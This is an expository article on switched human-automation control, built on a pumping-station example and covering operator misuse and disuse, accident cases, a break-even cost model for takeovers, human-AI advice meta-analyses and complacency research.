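# How human operators degrade automated systems, and how switched control limits the damage

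## Switched control and the operator's choices

Many machines that once needed a person at the controls now run automatically most of the time, with a person nearby who can take over. Examples include aircraft with autopilots, metro trains with an automatic driving mode, and cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The arrangement is called switched control if either the person or the automatic controller, but not both, runs the machine at any moment and control can pass between them.

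The operator is usually there as a safeguard, because automation tends to work well in the conditions its designers foresaw and can fail badly outside them. But operators sometimes take over from automation that was working well, leave it in control while it fails, or handle the transfer badly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have documented these failures for decades. Control engineers have designed schemes that limit the damage an operator's choices can do, but these schemes have a drawback when the automation is wrong.

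### A pumping station

In a simple example, a small station pumps water into a tank that supplies a town. The *process* is whatever someone wants to control, here the water level, which rises when the pump delivers more than the town draws and falls when it delivers less. A *controller* is whatever sets the pump speed in response to the level. The station has two. One is an automatic unit that reads the level from a float in the tank, compares it with a target of 3 metres, and adjusts the pump speed to close the gap. The other is the operator on duty, who can set the pump speed with a dial. A selector switch on the panel has two positions, AUTO and HAND. Its position, called the *control mode*, determines which controller's setting reaches the pump. The tank overflows at 5 metres, and the town loses pressure below 1 metre.

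On an ordinary night the automatic unit holds the level better than a person could, because it corrects the pump every few seconds without lapses. But if the float sticks at 2.8 metres, the unit keeps registering a shortfall of 20 centimetres and runs the pump too fast. The true level climbs from 3 metres by half a metre an hour, and the tank will overflow in four hours. The panel still shows 2.8 metres, but a painted scale on the tank wall shows the true level, so an operator who walks over and looks has plenty of time to switch to HAND.

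### Supervisory, switched and shared control

The distinction between *sharing* and *trading* control goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. Traded control is the older name for switched control and is still the common term in research on driving.

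Under shared control, the pump at the pumping station could always run at the average of the operator's setting and the automatic unit's. In cars, shared control is usually haptic. A motor applies a guiding torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and both forces turn the wheel. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, define shared control fairly narrowly. They exclude warning systems, because the driver still decides and acts alone, and computers that stabilise aircraft no human could fly unaided, because the human and the computer are then doing different tasks. A single vehicle can also combine shared and traded control. A driver with haptic steering and adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

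Supervisory control is a description of the person's job: setting goals for an automatic controller, watching it, and intervening when needed. An operator who raises the target level from 3 to 3.5 metres and leaves the selector on AUTO is supervising, and control has not changed hands. Most switched systems put the operator in this role most of the time, but supervision does not require switching. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, ran simulator trials of two ways to handle a severe fault such as a damaged control surface. In one, the pilot takes over from the autopilot. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supplies it with two parameter estimates that help it cope. Only the first is switched control. (Confusingly, their paper uses "shared control" as the label for both, and for true sharing as well. The looseness is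 common in this literature.)

Blame is easier to assign in a switched system than in a shared one, because a log of the selector position records whose command reached the pump at each moment. In a shared system, if the operator's dial was at 90%, the automatic unit's setting was 40% and the pump ran at 65%, both contributed to the overflow, and dividing responsibility between them requires an assumption about what each would have done alone. Even in a switched system, an operator who takes over with the water at 4.95 metres will probably be in control when it spills. The log shows who was in control, but assigning blame also requires asking who could have switched earlier and whether they had any reason to. People may overlook that second question. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, who asked participants to assign blame for a crash that followed a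 sudden automation failure. Respondents blamed the driver, who could in principle have prevented the crash by staying aware of the situation, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

The difference between switched and shared control also matters for proving limits. An engineer who wants to guarantee that the tank never overflows, whatever the operator does, can analyse a switched system's two modes separately, then the transfers between them. If a component blocks transfers of control to the operator when the level is above 4.5 metres, the operator's dial has no effect while the block lasts. In a shared system, the operator's input is normally part of the command at all times, so a proof has to cover every combination of the operator's and the automation's inputs at every moment.

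Switched control is not necessarily the better design. In a paper that De Winter and colleagues wrote as a debate, Abbink argues that the well-known problems of automation come from the choice to trade control, and that sharing control keeps drivers engaged enough to catch errors. A co-author replies that traded control is the most promising route to safer roads. Both sides agree that shared control works better in environments of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones. This view rests more on argument than on measurement because, by their account, only a few studies have tested the two side by side.

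### Who may start a transfer

Switched systems also differ in who is allowed to start a transfer. At the pumping station, only the operator can start one, so every wrong switch and every failure to switch is the operator's error.

A designer could give only the automation the right to switch modes. The unit would move itself to HAND and sound a horn when its readings stopped making sense, and would resume control once they recovered. This would prevent the operator from interrupting a working controller, but also from taking over when the unit missed a fault, such as a float stuck at a plausible reading of 2.8 metres.

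In many cars, either the driver or the automation can start a transfer of control. The driver turns cruise control on and off with a button, while advanced emergency braking activates by itself and overrides the driver when a collision is imminent.

The remaining option is to require the operator's agreement. The unit may request a handover, but it keeps running the pump until the operator presses a key to accept. This prevents control from passing to an operator who isn't there, but it also leaves a failing controller running the pump if nobody responds.

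The rules for switching control need not be the same in both directions. Automation that can give up control without the operator's agreement creates a hazard. Eraslan and colleagues point out that current autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which may bring the pilot back in at the worst possible time.

Researchers often describe such designs by their *level of automation*. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels, which run from a person doing everything, through a computer that suggests an action and waits for approval, to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added four stages of work (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The stages are more useful than the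 levels for understanding switched control. Turning the selector to HAND gives the operator the last two stages, but the panel still displays the reading from the float. An operator who takes over and then works from the panel will overfill the tank just as the automatic unit did. These models are less well supported as predictions of behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by David Kaber, agree with him that the existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

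### Four situations

The automation is *fit* at a given moment if leaving it in control would turn out better than handing the process to the operator, and *unfit* if it is failing and the operator would do better. In each case, either the automation or the operator may be in control, so there are four situations.

| | Automation in control | Human in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation fit** | Sound reliance: the float works and the selector is on AUTO | Needless takeover: the float works, but the operator has switched to HAND and holds the level less well |
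| **Automation unfit** | Missed takeover: the float has stuck and the selector is still on AUTO | Justified takeover: the float has stuck and the operator is working from the painted scale |

Whether the automatic unit is fit depends on how it compares with the operator. A float that reads 5 centimetres too high makes the unit slightly wrong all the time, but the unit is still fit because a drowsy operator with a dial would probably do worse. The operator may have no way of knowing whether the unit is fit. Someone who switches to HAND because a faulty alarm went off has made a needless takeover, even if it seemed sensible. The table therefore sorts outcomes, and showing that an operator is to blame takes a further argument.

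A single incident can pass through several situations. If the float sticks at 2 a.m. and the operator notices at 4 a.m., with the water at 4 metres, the station has spent two hours in a missed takeover and then moves to a justified one, with nothing spilled. If the operator had noticed at 6:30, the tank would have been overflowing for half an hour. Both cases count as a missed takeover, but the damage is very different, so measuring the loss requires a cost formula as well as a count of errors. A justified takeover can also go badly if the operator turns the dial the wrong way or is out of practice at running the pump by hand.

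The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-known missed takeover. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* recounts that the ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating position from speed and heading. The error accumulated for more than 24 hours. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course, and the crew followed the chart despite signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, discovering the failure when the ship ran aground.

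Needless takeovers rarely have consequences as visible as those of missed takeovers. An operator who holds the tank at an unsteady 3.3 metres by hand for a whole shift probably wastes some electricity, but nobody investigates. Accident reports are therefore likely to overstate how common missed takeovers are relative to needless ones.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for operators' choices about automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. A later chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), treats misuse and disuse as wrong choices between an automatic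 and a manual option, and adds that operators sometimes choose wrongly because they don't realise they have two options.

Misuse leads to missed takeovers and disuse to needless ones, but misuse and disuse are ways of treating a machine over time, while the four situations describe particular moments. An operator who never looks at the painted scale is misusing the automatic unit, even if the float never sticks and no takeover is missed. Leaving the selector on HAND from the first day is disuse, even though the operator never takes over from the automatic unit.

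Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, *abuse*, refers to designers automating functions, and managers introducing the result, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's job then tends to consist of whatever the automation leaves over. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If so, some of what looks like operator error starts with designers and managers. Lee and Seppelt make a similar point about the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. It can be described as a malfunction of an otherwise well-designed system, or as the result of an interface that failed to support the new navigation task and did nothing to counteract a general tendency to overrely on equipment that usually works. The second reading seems more useful, since a display with no indication of how good its position data were would have misled other crews too. But this crew had many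 other cues, so the poor interface doesn't excuse them entirely.

Managers played a much larger part in a 1996 collision on the Washington Metrorail. On the night of 6 January, a Red Line train under automatic control ran past the platform at Shady Grove station and hit a parked train in the yard beyond, killing the moving train's operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no defect in the train's brakes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the transit authority, identified a mismatch between the cars and the control system. The system's design was safe only if trains could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the specification for the cars' anti-skid braking guaranteed only 0.88 mph per second on slippery rails. The train had also overrun the previous station, so it missed its 59 mph speed command and defaulted to a limit of 75 mph.

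By the table above, this was a missed takeover, because the automation was unfit and in control. But seven weeks earlier, management had eliminated routine manual driving across the system, including in bad weather. Staff in the operations control centre did not recognise the danger as it developed, and the NTSB concluded that they would have lacked the authority to act even if they had, because executives had to approve certain decisions. The NTSB attributed the probable cause to failures by management and the board of directors. It was also concerned that the ban left train operators without regular practice in manual driving, which would make them worse at taking over when they had to.

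A loss like this one can't sensibly be attributed to the operator, who had no free choice of mode. The railway later moved far from the 1995 policy. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2024), which oversees the railway's safety, described certification work that might lead to automatic operation in specific circumstances. The draft plan for this kept manual mode for multiple scenarios.

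## When an operator makes the system worse, and by how much

To say that an operator made a system worse is to compare it with some other way of running the system. Operator-induced performance loss is the expected extra cost of the operator's decisions, measured against a stated baseline:

loss = expected cost with this operator − expected cost under the baseline

A negative loss means the operator helped. Whether the same operator appears to help or harm can depend on the baseline.

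### Four baselines

Suppose that the float at the pumping station sticks on 1% of nights. If nobody notices, the tank overflows, at a cost of 102 units. Running the pump by hand for a night costs 2 units in wasted electricity and unsteady pressure, whether or not the float works. A night on AUTO with a working float costs nothing extra. (These figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

*Automation alone* means that the selector stays on AUTO and nobody is there. The average loss is 0.01 × 102 = 1.02 units a night. *Human alone* means that the selector is on HAND every night, and the loss is 2 units a night. The *better of the two* is whichever has the lower average loss, here the automation. *Ideal switching* means taking over on exactly the nights when the float sticks. The average loss is then only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 units a night, but no real operator can match this, because it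 requires knowing at every moment whether the automation is fit.

A watchful operator catches 82% of stuck floats and takes over needlessly on 10% of the other nights, for an average cost of 0.40 units a night. A careless operator catches 33% and takes over needlessly on 20% of the other nights, for an average cost of 1.09 units a night.

| Baseline | Cost per night | Loss with the watchful operator | Loss with the careless operator |
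|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 1.02 | −0.62 | +0.07 |
| Human alone | 2.00 | −1.60 | −0.91 |
| Better of the two | 1.02 | −0.62 | +0.07 |
| Ideal switching | 0.02 | +0.38 | +1.07 |

The town would do slightly better without the careless operator. A manager who remembers running the pump by hand would still be pleased with that operator, because the station now costs little more than half as much to run as it did then.

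With these costs, the human alone does better than the automation alone when the float sticks on more than about 2% of nights. If it stuck on 5% of nights, the automation alone would cost 5.10 units and the human alone would still cost 2. The careless operator would cost 3.83, which is less than the automation alone but more than never using AUTO.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to buy the automatic unit should compare the combined system's performance with that of the human alone. Someone deciding whether to let the operator override the unit should compare it with that of the automation alone. Anyone free to choose either party should use the better of the two, which is a stricter standard. A comparison with ideal switching shows how much the system could still improve.

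### Missed and needless takeovers are different kinds of loss

If a float sticks and the operator sleeps through it, the town's tank overflows, just as it would have with nobody on duty. A missed takeover therefore adds nothing to the loss compared with automation alone, however bad the outcome.

Operators who miss more faults than expected do add to the loss, compared with the system the town was promised. Suppose the station's safety assessment assumed that operators would catch 82% of stuck floats, but they catch 33%. Each catch saves 100 units, because a night run by hand loses 2 units rather than 102, so the shortfall adds 0.01 × 0.49 × 100 = 0.49 units of loss a night. These operators are still better than none, but the assessment greatly overestimated how many stuck floats they would catch.

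This reasoning has two weak points. First, a takeover can come so late, or go so badly, that it leaves the system worse off than no takeover would have. Second, engineers who expect someone on duty may leave out protections they would have built into an unattended station, such as a second float or an automatic cut-off. The attended station should then be compared with the unattended one they would have built, and by that comparison a missed takeover can be a real loss.

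A needless takeover, in contrast, by definition makes a supervised system perform worse than the automation would alone. Leaving aside botched rescues, it is the only one of the two errors that can do this.

### The break-even test

Whether an operator helps overall depends on how the catches compare with the needless takeovers. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *f*, the failure rate: the fraction of nights on which the automation is unfit
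- *d*, the probability that the operator takes over in time on such a night
- *a*, the probability of a needless takeover on a night when the automation is fit
- *M*, the saving from each failure caught
- *T*, the cost of each needless takeover

Both *M* and *T* should reflect any loss caused by transferring control. At the station, *M* is 100 and *T* is 2.

Failures occur on a fraction *f* of nights, and the operator catches a fraction *d* of them, so catches save *f·d·M* a night on average. The automation is fit on the remaining 1 − *f* of nights, and needless takeovers on those nights cost (1 − *f*)·*a·T*. On every other night the automation runs as it would have with nobody there, so those nights drop out of the comparison. The operator therefore improves on automation alone only if

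*f·d·M* > (1 − *f*)·*a·T*

Rearranging gives the break-even rate of needless takeovers, above which the operator does more harm than good:

*a* = *f·d·M* / ((1 − *f*)·*T*)

The table gives this rate for two detection rates, 33% and 82%, which come from a laboratory experiment on how well people monitor automation.

| Failure rate | Break-even *a* if *d* = 0.33 | Break-even *a* if *d* = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
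| 1 in 100 | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

If the automated system fails on one night in 100, an operator who catches 82% of the failures can take over needlessly on two in five of the nights when it works before those takeovers cancel the benefit. If it fails on one night in 1,000, the limit falls to about one in 24.

In the same notation, the loss relative to ideal switching is *f*·(1 − *d*)·*M* from missed takeovers plus (1 − *f*)·*a·T* from needless ones. For the watchful operator, the two parts are about equal, at 0.18 and 0.20 units a night. The careless operator loses 0.67 units a night through missed takeovers and 0.40 through needless ones, so training that operator to look at the painted scale more often would reduce this loss more than training them to leave the switch alone. However, only needless takeovers can make an operator's results worse than those of automation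 alone.

### Why better automation leaves less room

Improving the automation gives the operator fewer chances to help but barely changes the number of chances to do harm. With a failure rate of 1%, the float sticks ten times in 1,000 nights. An operator who catches 82% of those failures saves about 820 units, enough to offset 410 needless takeovers. If a better float sticks only once in 1,000 nights, the same operator saves about 82 units, enough to offset 41. The number of nights on which the operator could take over needlessly rises slightly, from 990 to 999.

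A more reliable float can turn a useful operator into a harmful one, even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. When the float sticks on 1% of nights, the station's cost is 0.40 units a night with the watchful operator, 0.62 less than with automation alone. When the float sticks on 0.1% of nights, the cost with the same operator falls to 0.22, but that is 0.12 more than with automation alone, which would cost 0.10.

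This result assumes that *M* and *T* stay the same, but in many systems *M* is far larger than 50 times *T*. If catching a failure saved 10,000 units rather than 100, then even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, no number of needless takeovers could cancel the benefit of an operator who catches 82% of failures. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of dangerous machines that rarely fail, though it is weakened by the risk that a needless takeover will itself end in disaster. *T* is an average, and a small chance of catastrophe can account for most of it. If one needless takeover in 100 led to an extra loss of 10,000, *T* would rise from 2 to 102, and the break-even rate at 1 failure in 1,000 would be about 8%.

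The detection rate *d* may also fall, since people tend to watch reliable equipment less closely. If *d* falls as *f* falls, the break-even rate shrinks faster than it does in the table.

These quantities are hard to estimate for a real system. A float that sticks once in 1,000 nights fails about once in three years, so even a whole career at the station yields too few failures to estimate the operator's detection rate. Needless takeovers are more frequent but harder to recognise, because the log doesn't show how well the automatic unit would have done if left alone.

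### A person or a second sensor

The break-even test is a special case of a more general comparison. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses expected values, much as signal detection theory (the standard theory of how to tell a signal from noise) does. The inputs are each candidate's probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm, the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

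At the pumping station, the alternative to the operator might be a second float and a circuit that compares the two readings. When they disagree, the circuit switches the pump to a safe fixed speed, which costs 2 units a night, like running it by hand. With the same kinds of inputs, the operator is the better detector if

*f*·(*d*<sub>operator</sub> − *d*<sub>circuit</sub>)·*M* > (1 − *f*)·(*a*<sub>operator</sub> − *a*<sub>circuit</sub>)·*T*

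A circuit that never reacts has *d* and *a* equal to zero, which turns this back into the break-even test. Suppose instead that the circuit catches 90% of stuck floats and trips needlessly on 1% of good nights. At a failure rate of 1%, it saves 0.88 units a night, while the watchful operator saves 0.62. So the operator is better than a bare automatic unit but worse than a second float. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare one form of automation with another.

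If the automation never fails, the operator cannot pass the break-even test and can only do harm or make no difference. If the operator never takes over needlessly, any detection rate above zero is a benefit. If the operator's takeovers are unrelated to the state of the float, *d* equals *a* and the test reduces to *f·M* > (1 − *f*)·*T*, which is the condition for human alone to beat automation alone. Such an operator helps only if manual control is better anyway, in which case the selector should stay on HAND.

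When the operator and the automation are equally good on average, the test reduces to *d* > *a*, so switching is better than either one alone if the operator can tell a stuck float from a working one at all. The wider the gap in their average performance, the better the operator must be at making that distinction.

Criteria other than expected value can also be reasonable, and Sheridan and Parasuraman consider some. A town that cares most about avoiding floods might keep the watchful operator even with the better float, because the operator would cut floods from one in 1,000 nights to about one in 5,500. The town might consider that worth 0.12 units a night.

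### When an imperfect aid stops helping

Another line of research reverses the break-even test's comparison and judges the automation against the unaided person. People do a task such as spotting a target or monitoring an aircraft system, with or without an aid that points out the events they should respond to. The experimenters test how many mistakes the aid can make before people would do better without it.

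An aid is usually said to stop helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. This figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all events that it classified correctly. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

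Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a somewhat different set of studies, measuring the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between results. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide at best.

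A reliability figure also depends on which events are counted. At the pumping station, an alarm that never sounds is right on 99% of nights if its correct silences count. Rein and colleagues asked whether the Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft, was accurate enough to help them. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a success, and below the interval when they left those pairs out.

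A bad aid can do harm because people may keep depending on it even when they would perform better without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for harm at around 75% reliability. The paper also reports that when an aid is more reliable than the person, people perform better with it than alone, but worse than if they depended on it completely. An experiment that compares people only with and without the aid would show the improvement, but not that the person is now holding the system back.

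### People with AI advice, compared with the better party

The largest test of this pattern uses artificial intelligence (AI) systems that give advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The review expresses each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

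Human-AI combinations did much better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the preprint of the same analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), this deficit remained when the researchers left out any single effect size, experiment or paper.

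The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

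Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI with 73% accuracy advised people on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. When classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the advice. In terms of the break-even test, for every 100 AI answers, people judging reviews spoiled about four more than they repaired, while people judging birds repaired about 17 more than they spoiled.

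Ideal switching would have done better on both tasks. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one party would be right on about 88% of reviews and 95% of birds. (Errors usually overlap, since hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so the true ceilings are probably lower.)

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for people to repair. That can't explain the difference between the review and bird tasks, because the AI was equally accurate on both, so this example favours the first explanation. But it's a single example, and both effects could contribute to the results in the wider set of studies.

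*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the deficit disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in a later and almost entirely separate set of experiments, all on generative AI, so its earlier disappearance may not mean that newer systems are easier to work with. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.53).

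The 2026 analysis used only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes to compare human-AI combinations with the better of the person or the AI working alone, because most experimenters still don't measure the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring, but the exact figure needs independent checking. In an exploratory comparison, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

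Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the average *g* against the better party was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback. When people saw explanations of the AI's advice, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, it seems plausible that people who never learn how often the AI is wrong will be poor at deciding when to overrule it.

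### From advice to switching

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In a switched system, the automation's commands take effect unless someone steps in. An inattentive operator at the pumping station leaves the automatic unit in control and gets exactly the performance of automation alone, whereas an inattentive participant in an advice experiment still has to give an answer, possibly a worse one than the AI's. The deficit in the advice experiments therefore provides evidence mainly about needless takeovers and little about missed ones.

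Failure rates are very different too. The AI in the experiments was right 73% of the time, so people had plenty of errors to correct. With one failure in 1,000 nights, the operator has far less to gain by intervening and must also stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. Thirty laboratory trials don't test that sustained alertness, so the advice experiments probably make supervision look easier than it is here.

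The way experimenters measure performance may have the opposite effect and understate an operator's value. Many of them measured overall accuracy, which gives equal weight to a right answer the operator spoils and a wrong one the operator fixes. At the pumping station, catching a failure is worth 50 times as much as avoiding a needless takeover, so an operator can save the town money even while lowering the share of nights on which the right party is in control. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

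Advice experiments also usually use separate cases, so a mistake on one does not make the next one harder. In a switched system the process continues, so the operator may take over when a tank is about to overflow.

Operators also find it harder to learn from feedback when they take over, because a night without a flood looks the same whether they rescued the system or stepped in needlessly. If they leave the unit on AUTO, they eventually find out whether that was right, because the tank either overflows or doesn't. One remedy is to keep the automatic unit calculating in the background while the operator runs the pump, then use a simulation of the tank to estimate what level the unit would have held.

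## Complacency and how often operators check

An operator at the pumping station can catch a stuck float only by looking at the painted scale, so the detection rate in the break-even test depends heavily on how often the operator looks. Human-factors researchers call looking too rarely *complacency*. The everyday word suggests smugness or laziness, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gave it a working definition that mentions neither:

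- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate.
- The shortfall has an observable effect on performance, usually a failure that the person misses or notices late.

All three conditions must hold. An operator who sleeps through a night when the float works has monitored badly but missed nothing. If an operator checks as often as the station's rules require and still finds a stuck float too late, the rules are at fault.

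### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They ran two experiments with 40 participants, using a simple flight simulation on a PC. In the main experiment, participants did three tasks at once in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick, managed the aircraft's fuel, and watched engine gauges. An automatic routine dealt with most malfunctions on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

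The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it stayed constant, at about 88% or at little more than half. For others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Average reliability was similar in both groups, so the constancy seems to have lowered detection, though the periodic runs of failures may instead have reminded people to look.

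When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was.

Later experiments compared automation with doing the job by hand. Gawron's 2019 review of research on failure detection, *Is Something Wrong?*, describes work that Parasuraman and three colleagues summarised in 1996. People who monitored the engines themselves, alongside the other two tasks, detected 70% of malfunctions, so they missed three in ten even without automation to rely on. With automation doing the monitoring, they detected less than 40%. Pilots detected less than 60%, so professional experience didn't remove the problem.

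An earlier experiment, reported in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), found no such effect. Participants watched simulated air traffic for two hours, some with a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Overall, people who had been relying on it noticed the conflicts about as efficiently as people who had never had it. The usual explanation is that participants had nothing else to do, which fits the near-perfect detection in the single-task condition of the 1993 experiment. But two failures per person is also a small number for concluding that there is no effect.

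Failures in most of these simulations come every few minutes, whereas a pilot might have a serious autopilot failure once in a career. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. This design is closer to real supervision than the 1993 one, although half an hour is still much shorter than a night shift.

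Drivers can miss failures as well. In a 1999 simulator study, 20 people rode in a car that kept its own speed and distance on an automated highway. The system then failed in a staged emergency, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from the vehicle in front. Half of the drivers did not take over. De Waard, the traffic psychologist who led the study, records this outcome as "no response" in a later set of lecture slides, *Automatisch rijden* ("Automatic driving"). With only 20 drivers in the study, the true share who would fail to take over could plausibly lie between 30% and 70%. Drivers also reported less mental effort when the car drove itself.

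The result is a clear case of missed takeover, but it's weaker evidence of complacency. A driver who never looked at the gap and a driver who watched it close while expecting the system to brake would both show up as "no response", and only the first was failing to monitor. (Mistaken beliefs about what automation can do are a separate problem, called overtrust.)

### Attention as the explanation

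Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how operators divide limited attention among several tasks. Operators have to keep attending to manual tasks, because a marker that nobody steers drifts off target within seconds. Nothing forces them to attend to an automated task until it fails, so they shift attention away from it, and they shift more of it when the automation performs more steadily. On this account, operators stay busy, moving their attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel.

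This explains why the effect depends on operators having several tasks and why it takes some time to appear. It also predicts that making the gauges more prominent won't necessarily help, since a person can look at a display without taking in what it shows. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this by moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen. Participants still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. The study had only 12 participants, but the pattern matched the earlier result.

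Whether operators catch a failure depends heavily on how noticeable it is. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots flew final approaches in a simulator and the autopilot sometimes failed. When it slowly steered the aircraft off course, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds on average to notice. When it stopped controlling and left the aircraft as it was, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds. A caution light reduced the number of misses. The stuck float at the pumping station is like the second kind of failure, because the panel keeps showing the same plausible number.

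Gawron calls the research comparing manual and automatic control "both sparse and contradictory". In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling both axes of flight, one or neither. They missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in a series of experiments with a simpler tracking task. People detected failures faster and more accurately when they controlled the system than when they watched it.

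Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice its failures if the controls give them useful cues and the workload leaves them free to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling the system just takes up attention. This seems plausible, since landing blind is far more demanding than following a target with a joystick. The attention account can therefore explain both results. But it didn't predict which task would produce which result, so the results support it less than they would if it had.

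### When looking less often is right

An operator who misses a failure hasn't necessarily checked too rarely. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, made this objection to the experiments of the 1990s. An operator with several things to watch can't watch all of them constantly, so even with a perfect strategy they will miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on whether the idea is useful in accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher must first work out how often the operator should have looked.

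In a simple model, an operator checks the system every *τ* hours and always detects any existing failure. Failures occur at an average rate of *λ* per hour. Each check causes a loss of *c*, and each hour of undetected failure causes a loss of *m*.

Checking costs *c*/*τ* per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, *τ*/2, and costs *mτ*/2. With *λ* failures an hour, the total cost per hour is

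*C*(*τ*) = *c*/*τ* + *λmτ*/2

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*τ*² + *λm*/2, to zero gives the best interval:

*τ*\* = √(2*c*/(*λm*))

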